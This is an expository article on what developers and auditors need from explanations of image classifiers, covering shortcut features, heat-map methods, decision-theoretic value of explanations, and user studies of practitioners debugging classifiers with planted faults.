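# What developers and auditors need from explanations of image classifiers

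## Who asks for explanations of image classifiers, and what for

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "malignant" or "pneumonia". Most are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives the picture as a grid of pixel values. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each label. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the program returns the label with the highest probability.

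Developers train an image classifier on images that people have already labelled, rather than writing down the rule that leads from pixels to label. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights in small steps to bring its outputs on those images closer to the labels. Developers hold back some of the labelled images, and after training they measure the test accuracy, which is the share of these images that the classifier labels correctly.

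A trained classifier's learned mechanism is the features it responds to and the way it combines them into an output. Test accuracy measures whether the outputs match the labels, and classifiers with very different mechanisms can reach the same accuracy. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a discussion of how to audit AI systems, that one training set can produce many models that differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on other training choices.

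### What test accuracy hides

A hypothetical hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and half of its images show pneumonia. The ward for the sickest patients uses a small metal marker on its X-rays, so the marker appears in 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the healthy ones. A classifier that ignored the lungs and predicted pneumonia whenever the marker was present would be right for 95% of both sick and healthy patients. Its test accuracy would also be 95%, because the held-out images come from the same wards with the same markers. At a second hospital, where half the patients are also sick but the marker is unrelated to disease, the same classifier would be right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

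Suppose the developers also had a classifier that did use the lungs and was right on 90% of images at both hospitals. If they chose by test accuracy, they would reject it and keep the other one.

The test set contains evidence against the marker rule. About 50 of the 1,000 test images break the pattern by showing either a sick patient without a marker or a healthy patient with one, and the marker rule gets all of them wrong. But these errors look much like any other classifier's errors, so someone has to think of sorting them by marker to see what they have in common.

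The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection with the task. Researchers also call shortcuts spurious correlations, or Clever Hans features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. An unknown shortcut is one that the person inspecting the model does not suspect in advance. Someone who suspects the marker can test for it fairly easily by painting it out, running the classifier again and comparing the results, but they can't do this for a shortcut they haven't thought of. Shortcuts of this kind occur in real hospital data.

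### Developers and auditors

A developer is someone who builds or changes a model and can retrain it. In the hospital example, the developer wants to learn that the marker is the problem and then fix it by collecting other images, masking the marker or changing the training.

An auditor judges a finished model against stated requirements to decide whether, say, the second hospital may use it. Cen and Alur divide auditors by their relation to the organisation being audited. Internal auditors work for the organisation. External auditors are independent, but the organisation hires them, usually under a contract that fixes the scope of the work. Third-party auditors have no such contract and may come from a regulator, a newspaper or a non-profit. Auditors can review a system's past record or, as in the hospital's case, assess the system before anyone has used it on patients.

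*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) notes that builders of rule-based expert systems around 1980 wanted explanations for two reasons, to test the system and to win its users' trust. The paper divides the people who now want explanations into four communities. Developers want quality assurance, including help with testing and debugging an application and making it more robust. Theorists want to understand neural networks themselves. Ethicists, a broad group that includes lawyers, policy-makers and journalists, want assurance of fairness and accountability, including compliance with the law. Users want to know whether to act on an output. Auditors are not a separate community here, but their motives are closest to those of the ethicists. An earlier framework by some of the same researchers included auditors under the role of "system examiner".

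Preece and colleagues separate these interests with a distinction from software engineering. Verification asks whether the builders built the system right, and validation asks whether they built the right system. They suggest that developers and theorists lean towards verification, and so towards explanations drawn from the model's inner workings, while ethicists and users lean towards validation, for which an account of what the system does and does not do may be enough. They admit that this risks overgeneralising. The division also fits the marker example badly. A classifier that relies on the marker has passed its tests and contains no programming error, yet both the developer who wants to fix it and the auditor who wants to stop it need to know something about its inner workings.

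Preece and colleagues propose a single explanation in layers, and illustrate it with an invented wildlife-monitoring system. The bottom layer marks the parts of a photograph that led to the label "gorilla". The second layer identifies those parts as real gorilla features. The top layer uses photographs of humans to show that the system does not label them as gorillas. They did not build or test such an explanation. Still, the example shows that the top layer, which concerns an error the system must never make, differs in kind from the bottom layer, which concerns a single photograph.

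*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how organisations used explanations in practice, based on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the rest could speak about how their organisations used them. Explanations went overwhelmingly to machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before deployment, and seldom to the people the models affected. Bhatt and colleagues call this checking "auditing", but most of the engineers who did it could also retrain the model, which makes them developers in the sense above. The financial firms came closer to a true audit, because regulation required every deployed model to pass a review by internal risk and legal teams. The firms hoped explanations would help those teams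 judge whether a model was sound.

The interviews are now more than six years old, but a recent survey gives a similar picture. In *Position*, a paper that calls on the field to settle its goals before inventing more methods, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project with explanations. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of them and regulatory compliance for 8.8% (three people). The exact percentages are unreliable because the sample was small, the respondents worked on all kinds of models, and, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Still, both studies suggest that developers have a fair amount of experience with explanations and auditors have rather little.

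Job titles are a poor guide to which of the two goals a person has. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to frameworks that derive people's needs from their role or level of expertise. They describe what people know separately from what they are trying to do, which they divide into long-term goals, nearer objectives and concrete tasks. Two of the objectives are "debug or improve a model" and "ensure compliance with standards or regulations". An auditor may well want feature-level detail that other frameworks reserve for engineers, and a radiologist with no training in machine learning may be the first to notice that something is wrong with the model. One task can also serve both objectives. Detecting mistaken or arbitrary behaviour helps a developer find something to repair and helps an auditor check compliance with a rule.

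"Developer" and "auditor" are best understood as two roles that one person may fill in the same week. The developer decides what to change in a classifier, and the auditor decides whether to approve it.

### Heat maps, concept vectors and counterfactual images

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers a classifier's behaviour over a class or a whole dataset. Every method that Bhatt and colleagues found in deployment was local. Three kinds of explanation recur in work on image classifiers.

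A heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, marks how much each pixel or region of one image contributed to one output. Some methods cover or alter parts of the image and record how much the output changes. Others calculate from the network's arithmetic how the score would respond to a vanishingly small change in each pixel. For the marker classifier, a good heat map would highlight the marker, and a developer who saw this on a few images would have an excellent clue. But a heat map shows only location, so if the marker lies across the collarbone, the map does not show whether the metal or the bone was responsible. Preece and colleagues warn about confirmation bias, because a map that highlights something plausible convinces people too easily unless they also see contrasting cases. Heat maps are also hard to combine across many images. One company in the interviews by Bhatt and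 colleagues detected facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers could use the heat maps for one video to work out why the model had reported a smile that was not there, but they found no useful way to combine maps over 100 million frames. They did discover that their detector for raised cheeks relied on a shortcut, responding to the mouth because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling.

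A concept vector represents a visual property that a person can name, such as "cactus" or "blue-whitish veil", a bluish haze that dermatologists look for on moles. A researcher gathers images with the concept and images without it, runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its inner layers outputs. The concept vector is the direction in the space of those activations that best separates the two sets. The researcher can then compute how the logit for a class changes as the activations move along that direction. This step is necessary because the activations may encode a concept that doesn't affect the network's output. Repeating the calculation over many images makes the result global. With the marker as the concept, the method would return a number for the whole pneumonia class. However, someone must first propose the marker, which is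 difficult when the shortcut is unknown. Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem because they extract directions from the activations without being given concepts, and people name the directions afterwards. Some researchers also trace circuits, which are sets of internal features together with the connections through which they produce an output.

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image, made to show what changes the classifier's output. Bhatt and colleagues give the usual formula: for a classifier f, an input x and a distance measure d, find the c that minimises d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x). In other words, find the smallest change that flips the label. The same formula also describes adversarial examples, where the label flips because of pixel changes so slight that a person may not see them. Useful methods therefore restrict the search to changes that a person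 can see and that could occur in a real photograph. The simplest counterfactual is an edit by hand. If painting out the marker on an X-ray lowers the pneumonia probability from 0.97 to 0.08 (invented numbers again), then the marker was driving that output, and the drop shows by how much. This inference holds only if the edit changes nothing else. If a generated image removes the marker but also clears up the lungs a little, either change could explain the lower probability.

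All three can be wrong about the model. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true mechanism. One way to test an explanation method is to use a control classifier, trained so that the feature it should rely on is known beforehand. If the method fails to find that feature, the method is at fault. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% of respondents had used feature attribution, the family that includes heat maps. 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

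### How the purpose decides the content

Moshkovitz and colleagues want definitions of explanation to start from its intended use, such as debugging or auditing. They analysed 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 with the help of a language model and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. One of the more detailed attempts at such a definition comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

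Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a piece of information that is worth as much as the decisions it improves. Their account has these ingredients:

- a state s, the fact the decision-maker does not know, with a prior probability for each possible state;
- a set of actions a;
- a utility function u(a, s), which scores each action in each state;
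- a signal v, whatever the decision-maker gets to see before acting.

Without the signal, an ideal decision-maker chooses the action with the highest average utility under the prior, which gives R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]. With the signal, they can choose a different action for each value v of the signal, and the average result is R = E over v of (max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]). The value of the information is R − R₀. It is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal, and it is zero whenever the signal would not change the action they choose.

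The running example is a physician who must decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is sick and 0 if the patient is healthy, while not doing one scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, the physician should do the biopsy when the probability of disease is above 0.5, so an explanation that raises the physician's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change the decision.

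Guo and colleagues also describe debugging and auditing in this form. For debugging, the action is the choice of a repaired model and the utility is its accuracy on new test data. If the new data come from the hospital with the markers, removing the shortcut may lower the measured accuracy, and the developer would then score higher by leaving the fault in. The new data therefore have to come from a source where the markers don't predict the label. For auditing, their example is a researcher who must name the bias in a language model's training data and scores 1 for the right answer. That researcher is looking for a cause, whereas most auditors have to decide whether to approve a model.

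A hypothetical approval decision shows how much the two purposes can differ. In this example, 30% of the models that reach an auditor are faulty. Approving a sound model is worth +1, approving a faulty one is worth −4, and rejecting any model is worth 0. An auditor with no other information should reject everything, because approval yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average. Two explanation methods can flag models as suspect. The stronger method flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. The weaker flags 50% of the faulty models and the same 20% of the sound ones.

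With the stronger method, 0.56 of all models are sound and unflagged, and 0.06 are faulty and unflagged. Approving the unflagged models and rejecting the rest yields 0.56 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.32. Rejecting every model yields 0, so the explanation is worth 0.32. With the weaker method, 0.15 of all models are faulty and unflagged, so approving the unflagged ones would yield 0.56 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.04. The auditor still does best to reject every model, so the explanation is worth nothing.

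A developer using the same weak method is better off. Suppose each fault found is worth 4 and each false lead wastes 0.5. Following up every flag then has a net value of 4 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.53.

| Invented example | Stronger method | Weaker method |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Sound models flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is faulty | 9.7% | 21.1% |
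| Value to the auditor | 0.32 | 0 |
| Value to the developer | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The third row explains the result. At these stakes, approval makes sense only when the chance of a fault is below 20%, and the weaker method leaves it at 21.1%. If 25% of models had been faulty instead of 30%, the same method would have been worth 0.10 to the auditor. That row matters to the auditor, who bears the consequences of the faults that the method misses. It doesn't enter the developer's calculation, which depends on the flagged models because the developer benefits from the faults that the method finds. For the developer, a lead is worth following once the chance of a real fault exceeds one in nine.

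The developer's figure depends on the assumption that, without the explanation, the developer has no lead to follow and gains nothing. This is reasonable for an unknown shortcut, because a developer can't act on the mere possibility that the model is faulty somewhere. A developer who could investigate every model with little effort would find all the faults and gain 0.85 per model without any flags, so the weaker method would add nothing for that developer either.

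In this example the stronger method is better for everybody. Guo and colleagues borrow a test for this from the statistician David Blackwell: one signal is more informative than another if it does at least as well under every possible utility function. Often neither signal passes. A third method might flag 50% of the faulty models but only 1% of the sound ones. It would be worth 0.09 to the auditor, well below 0.32. A developer who loses 4 on each false lead, perhaps because checking one means collecting new X-rays, would get 0.57 from it but only 0.40 from the method the auditor prefers. Which of the two methods explains better therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

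Guo and colleagues prove that if an explanation is a function of the input and the prediction, an ideal reasoner who already has both learns nothing from it. They sensibly conclude that explanations help people because people are not ideal reasoners and cannot extract everything the images contain. Explanations could also help auditors distinguish classifiers that give the same outputs. Two classifiers may agree on every available image even though one uses the lungs and the other the marker, and an explanation drawn from their internal activations could tell them apart.

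Cen and Alur start from statistics and reach a compatible view of the auditor's task. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The requirement is expressed as a function g, and a classifier f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the marker, g might be the share of X-rays whose label changes when someone removes the marker, minus a permitted 1%. The auditor collects evidence and applies a decision rule. The rule's false positive rate is how often it condemns a compliant model, and its true positive rate is how often it catches a non-compliant one. The stronger method above is such a rule, with a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%. The auditor must also decide whether to presume compliance when the evidence is weak, which puts the burden of proof on the auditor, or non-compliance, which puts it on the company. In the invented case, the stakes put the burden on the company, because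 they lead an auditor with no information to reject the model.

Under this scheme, the evidence does not have to be an explanation. Cen and Alur hold that an auditor must at least be able to submit inputs and see outputs. That is enough to test a suspected marker, because the auditor can edit the images and count the changed labels. Explanations become important to an auditor when the shortcut is unknown and the auditor has no edit to try yet. Cen and Alur also concede that a company found non-compliant may not learn from the verdict what to do about it, and its developers need to find that out.

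Put together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask of any explanation of an image classifier.

1. **Which feature does the classifier respond to?** "Something in the upper left corner" is weaker than "the metal marker", and a developer and an auditor may each need the stronger answer.
2. **On how many images?** A feature that matters in three X-rays out of 10,000 calls for a different response from one that decides half of them.
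3. **Does changing the feature change the output, and by how much?** A feature may show up in a heat map, or in the activations, and have little effect on the label.
4. **Where can a developer act?** The answer may be the training images, the training procedure or a particular part of the network. An explanation that leads to none of these leaves the fault in place.
5. **Against what requirement, and with what error rate, can an auditor judge?** Without a requirement there is nothing to pass or fail, and without an error rate nobody knows how many faulty models pass.

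## Practitioners debugging a faulty bird classifier

In two studies, researchers from Delft University of Technology gave practitioners a flawed image classifier to take over and examined how they looked for its faults. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, built a debugging tool that offered many kinds of explanation and watched 18 people use it for an hour each. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would handle a similar model with their usual methods.

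### An intern's classifier with planted faults

Participants in the 2022 study read a scenario in which a company wanted to help bird lovers identify the birds they see. An intern had collected web images of ten species, trained a neural network on them and left. The participants had to decide whether the company could deploy the model and, if not, what to improve and how, so each faced both the auditor's question and the developer's. All 18 had worked with machine learning, but six had built at most one image model, and seven had been building them for four years or more.

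The researchers controlled what the network learned by choosing its training images. Every training image of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training image did, so the network learned to recognise the species by the cactus. It made errors when test images showed gila woodpeckers without one. Hooded mergansers, which are ducks, appeared with water in both the training and test images, so the network classified them correctly by recognising the water.

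Balayn and colleagues call a wrong output an explicit failure and a right output reached through the wrong features an implicit failure. A shortcut can produce either, depending on the test images as well as the network. The classifier's reliance on cacti caused visible errors only because the researchers had left cacti out of some test images.

Two more planted faults involved features that belong to the bird but are not enough to identify it. The network learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true of the males, so it failed on the yellow females. It recognised monk parakeets by their green colour alone, which worked because no other species in the set was green.

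### What the practitioners wanted to know

Before building the tool, Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and collected their questions about a model. They combined these questions with ideas from the research literature into nine functions. The percentages in the table are the researchers' illustrative examples, not measurements.

| Function | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
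| Performance by class | Which species does the model get wrong, and what does it take them for? | Pine grosbeaks labelled as American goldfinches |
| Browsing the data | What do the images of a class have in common? | Cacti in the gila woodpecker images |
| Local explanation | Which features of this image led to this output? | A heat map that highlights the cactus under one bird |
| Global explanation | Which features does the model generally use for this class? | "Cactus" in 80% of the images labelled gila woodpecker |
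| Comparison | Why did two images get the same label, or different ones? | Cactus pixels in a correct case, wing pixels in a wrong one |
| Ranking | Which features matter most, and which lead to errors? | Cactus: 90% correct; breast and belly: 20% correct |
| What-if query | What would the model output if the cactus were absent? | Images with a cactus against images without one |
| Search | Does the model use this feature at all? | A query for "water" |
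| Domain knowledge | Which features should the model use? | Gila woodpeckers have brown bodies, hairy woodpeckers white ones |

Only a few practitioners raised what-if questions, and nobody asked for a search function, because they were used to searching through images by hand. Some thought a developer had to learn about the subject before looking at the model, while others never explicitly consulted domain knowledge.

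The ranking example shows why domain knowledge matters for finding shortcuts. A developer who ranks features by how often they lead to errors would try to fix the breast and belly features, which an ornithologist would want the model to use, and ignore the cactus feature, which nearly always leads to the right answer. Error rates don't distinguish legitimate features from shortcuts, so someone has to know that a cactus is not part of a woodpecker.

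The tool's local explanations were heat maps, with a list of what each one highlighted. Its global explanations came from a method called SECA, which makes heat maps for a random sample of test images. Crowd workers name what the highlighted pixels show, such as "cactus" or "green wing", and SECA searches the resulting table for features, or combinations of features, that tend to occur with a particular output. This produces a list in plain words with percentages, which several practitioners had asked for. But any error in the heat maps carries over to the list, and because the heat maps show only location, a worker who writes "green wing" is guessing what the network responded to.

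The what-if queries also had a weakness. Editing images well is difficult, so the tool compared the classifier's outputs on existing images with and without the feature. If every photograph with a cactus also had a bright desert sky, this comparison could not separate the effect of the cactus from that of the sky, whereas painting out the cactus could.

### What they found and what they missed

Two thirds of the participants found faults. On average they identified 3.5 faults with a sensible correction, and the best participant reached seven. A well-described fault without a correction counted as half. These totals include some help, because after free exploration the researchers took everyone through four specific failures. Three of the most experienced participants found fewer than two faults because they did not want to reason about features at all. Balayn and colleagues left these three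 out of their plots and may also have left them out of the average.

The study had no comparison group working without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the success was due to them. Balayn and colleagues do report that the participants checked their ideas more often, and proposed more precise corrections, than the practitioners in the preparatory interviews. Those practitioners had discussed a different classifier and had no working tool, so the comparison is loose. The participants' corrections were specific enough to be useful. Five participants suggested changing the list of classes, for example by giving male and female pine grosbeaks separate labels. Three traced errors to how the intern had processed the images, such as using a resolution too low to distinguish similar species.

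The participants mostly missed the implicit failures until the researchers prompted them. They started from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model gives each label to each species, and went to the cells with many errors. They saw no reason to look further at classes with high accuracy, so they didn't examine the water behind the mergansers. Those who found implicit failures unprompted did so in three ways. Some noticed them by chance while studying errors, because the tool displayed correctly labelled images next to the wrong ones and the heat maps on the correct ones also highlighted the background. Others read down the global list and noticed words like "water" and "branch", which don't describe a bird. Others deliberately opened the cells for correct answers and checked the features there. The global list was the quickest of the three, and five participants used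 it to judge the features class by class.

Participants used local and global explanations for different purposes. Those who suspected a feature after seeing a few heat maps could check the global list to see whether it was common, and those who began with the list could open some images to see what a word like "red" referred to. Frequent faults were easier to find in the list, but participants needed the images to find rare ones. For example, the model classified one American goldfinch, a yellow bird, as a pine grosbeak. The global list showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks, and the image showed that its brightness had given the goldfinch a reddish patch. Explaining the error required both sources, since the list contained nothing about brightness. When the model classified a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, only two participants, both experienced, offered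 a plausible cause. The others said they had no second example to compare it with.

The explanations also led people to wrong diagnoses. Some participants assumed that whatever the heat map highlighted in a correctly labelled image must be a good feature, and that the features in wrongly labelled images must be bad. By that reasoning the cactus would count as a good feature, when it is a bad one. Others formed a theory from very few images and, without checking it, proposed corrections for a fault that didn't exist. One participant decided early on that the model had a colour bias for most species, found images that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for anything else. The global list could also mislead, because a striking feature might occur in only a handful of images. Many participants preferred explanations restricted to two species at a time, because these matched the cell of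 the confusion matrix they were looking at, but a feature that separates two species may hardly matter when the model has to choose among all ten.

Few participants questioned the explanations themselves. Two asked how the tool computed its heat maps, and four had doubts about the global list. No one considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise, although there is serious doubt about the reliability of heat maps.

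The most experienced participants were the least willing to try new kinds of explanation and stayed with the heat maps they knew. People with less experience moved more freely between kinds. Only half of the participants used the query function, although it was the most direct way to check a suspicion. One participant who saw its value worked with medical images, knew that models can pick up on pacemakers in X-rays, and wanted to search for such features by name.

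### How developers work without the tool

The 2023 interviews concerned a classifier that tells blind people which of five rooms they are in. Participants were again told that an intern had trained the model on web images and then left. They saw the model's accuracy, its confusion matrix and some sample images, and described aloud what they would do next. They came from 17 organisations, and all had at least three years of professional experience. The 2022 study's preparatory interviews also numbered 18 and concerned a scene classifier, so they may be the same interviews. If they are, the two studies are less independent than they look.

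Nearly all the participants mentioned heat maps and no other kind of explanation. Balayn and colleagues identify four uses for them:

- to find features that explain the model's errors and suggest a change to the training data;
- to judge from the general shape of the highlighted areas whether the model has learned anything sensible or has merely memorised its training images;
- to make a last check of a finished model on a random selection of images;
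- to explain the model to clients and other people outside the team.

Participants with little experience thought only of the first use. The last check resembles what an auditor does, but a quick look at random maps can easily miss uncommon problems. If a shortcut determines 3% of a model's outputs and a developer looks at 20 maps, the chance that none of the images involves the shortcut is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. This assumes that the maps are perfect and that the viewer would notice the problem at once.

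Debugging ordinary software involves forming a hypothesis about the cause of a failure and testing it before changing the code. Most participants skipped that test. Once they suspected a cause, they made a correction, retrained the model and checked whether it had improved. Only three described another way to test a hypothesis, by finding or altering images to show only the suspected feature or everything except it. One, who suspected that the model associated white surfaces with kitchens, would have masked everything that was not white to see whether the probability of "kitchen" rose.

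Testing by retraining is probably slower, and the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer adds 500 photographs of kitchens in other colours and accuracy goes up. The model may have stopped relying on white, or it may have benefited from having more training photographs. The participants who knew about masking agreed that it was difficult, and researchers have since tried to automate this kind of test.

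The experienced participants also examined the content of the photographs only as a last resort. They tried other architectures and training settings first, because they had a routine for those. A classifier can still rely on a shortcut in the training images after all of that tuning, and tuning for accuracy may even strengthen that reliance.

### When is the model ready?

The participants disagreed about what would make the room classifier fit for use. One wanted accuracy above 95%, because blind people would depend on it. Others would have compared it with existing models or with how often people disagree about the same photographs, and some would have left the decision to the client. None of them had a precise way to judge how serious each kind of failure was. They lacked the requirement an auditor would need to pass or fail the model.

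Participants disagreed most sharply about features. Seventeen of the 18 discussed them at some point, but three quarters of those with moderate or long experience of image models mentioned looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." Another pointed out that nobody can interpret how the human brain works either.

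A few participants had a better argument for ignoring features. They would test the model on new images that represent its actual use and, if it stayed accurate, accept a feature that makes no sense to a person. This can be reasonable. If an app's users only ever see mergansers on water, the app can rely on the water without losing accuracy. But the test requires images from the place of use, which contracts or privacy rules may make unavailable, and the argument holds only as long as the correlation does. The room classifier was trained on polished web photographs, while its users would take ordinary pictures at home, perhaps in bad light. Only two participants worried about such natural differences between the training images and the real ones.

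A developer who stops examining a model once its accuracy is high has no record of which features it uses, so they cannot give an auditor that evidence.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Both Delft studies were small and used invented tasks. The bird study covered ten species, which require a much shorter list of features than hundreds of classes would, and none of its participants was an expert on birds. The studies' tools are also old by now, and didn't include a language model to caption images or suggest what the errors had in common.

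The finding that developers seldom test their hypotheses has held up in later interviews, though with even fewer participants. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer-vision engineers at a technology company. The engineers usually went straight from a suspected cause to a change in the model, the data or the metrics. Some made changes based on a few bad examples. Others collected evidence by hand, and one spent an hour or two picking out images of faces with a particular feature, partly because they had to justify requesting new data from another team. An engineer working on food detection had found that the worst images of burgers all had other dishes in the background, but couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread or something else was causing the problem.

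For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) spoke to only four people, all academic researchers, and not all of them worked with images. These researchers also relied on manual inspection, print statements and their own scripts, and one complained that tutorials cover how to build a model but never what might go wrong with it. Similarly, none of the Delft participants had ever been taught a procedure for finding faults.

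Habits in choosing and checking explanations have not changed much either. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. That check can go badly wrong when the classifier has learned a shortcut. A heat map that highlights the cactus correctly shows what the bird classifier relies on, even though it contradicts what an ornithologist knows about identifying birds.

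Developers now have more help forming and testing hypotheses. VibE, the tool that Yuan and colleagues built after their interviews, sorts images into groups with similar content. For each group, a language model compares captions of ten images on which the classifier did badly with captions of ten on which it did well, and generates ten possible differences. The developer can then search the whole dataset for one of these, such as "people wearing hats", and check whether the classifier does worse on those images, with a confidence interval for each group's average. Most of the Delft participants skipped this step. However, the tool works from errors and does not examine the model's internals. If every output in a group is right, it has no bad images to compare with the good ones, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly high performance makes it hard to generate useful suggestions.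 The tool would probably miss the problem with the mergansers on the water, as did the people who started from the confusion matrix.

Another approach is to use a classifier whose features a person can inspect directly. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students looked at the concepts such classifiers used and marked the spurious ones, though in only six debugging sessions. One of the datasets was Waterbirds, where the background tends to indicate the type of bird. A developer who can see the concepts can object to "water" even if every predicted label is right. Half of the tasks used a method that converts an ordinary trained network into such a classifier, so someone who inherits a network like the intern's could try this too.

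Some of the newer research on practitioners no longer studies classifiers. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine practitioners and researchers about how people judge the quality of explanations that language models and vision-language models write themselves, especially across a whole dataset. Three of the nine had never had to judge them.

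## Heat maps tested on classifiers with planted faults

Hardly any of the practitioners in the bird study asked whether their heat maps were correct. Researchers have tested the correctness of heat maps on control classifiers with planted faults. The results depend partly on the method used to compute the map.

### How heat maps work

The simplest heat map, the input gradient, gives each pixel the value |∂S/∂xᵢ|, where S is the logit for the class in question and xᵢ is the pixel's value. This measures how fast the logit changes as the pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. These maps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients over copies of the image with random noise added.

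Because the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, it can be zero for an important pixel. For example, an invented classifier takes two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes the logit S = 4 × min(x₁, 0.5) + x₂. If both pixels are white, S is 3. The gradient is 1 for the second pixel but 0 for the first, because S doesn't change while the first pixel stays above 0.5. Yet turning the first pixel black would lower S by 2, twice as much as turning the second black.

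Integrated gradients avoid this problem by following the logit all the way from a baseline image b, usually an all-black one, to the actual image x:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the pixel's average gradient as α goes from 0 to 1 and the image brightens from black to full brightness. In the example, the first pixel's gradient is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. The second pixel's gradient is 1 throughout. The two values add up to 3, the difference between the logits of the image and the baseline. A drawback of the black baseline is that xᵢ − bᵢ is 0 for any pixel that is black in the image, so the map would show nothing at a black marker even if the classifier relied on it.

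Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, such a layer outputs a stack of small grids A¹, A², …, and each grid has high values where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative sums to zero:

wₖ = average over i, j of ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

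map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which makes the map look smooth even when the grid is coarse. In some networks, the grid has only 2 × 2 cells for an image of 64 × 64 pixels.

The input gradient shows sensitivity to tiny changes, integrated gradients show each pixel's share of the difference from a baseline, and Grad-CAM shows roughly where the patterns that raise the logit occur. All three mark only locations, so a map that highlights the sky behind a bird doesn't show whether the classifier is using the sky's colour, its smoothness or the absence of leaves.

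### Which faults the maps reveal

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested fifteen heat-map methods on three classes of fault. Data faults lie in the training images or their labels, model faults lie in the network's weights, and test-time faults arise when the network receives images unlike those in its training set.

The first data fault was a shortcut. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers scored the heat maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They first compared each map with the same method's map of the empty background,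 leaving out the animal's area, and found similarities between 0.78 and 0.98. They then compared the maps with a plain mask that marked only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this comparison, but two scored below 0.08, and one of those two had the highest score on the first comparison. Most of the methods revealed the background, but a method's score can depend heavily on what its map is compared with.

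The maps were little help in detecting the second data fault, wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. Test-time faults were also hard to see. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photographs. The maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

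For the model fault, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This also tests faithfulness in general, because a map that stays the same after the weights are replaced can't describe what those weights had learned. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while computing the gradient, and several related methods failed this randomisation check because their maps hardly changed when the higher layers were randomised.

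Developers and auditors don't need a heat map to detect random weights. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, a paper on text classifiers, that this fault makes the outputs wrong, so ordinary accuracy figures reveal it. They see explanations as useful mainly for models that give right answers for wrong reasons.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. With the input gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the maps for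 the classifier that relied on the background did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some recommended that classifier anyway.

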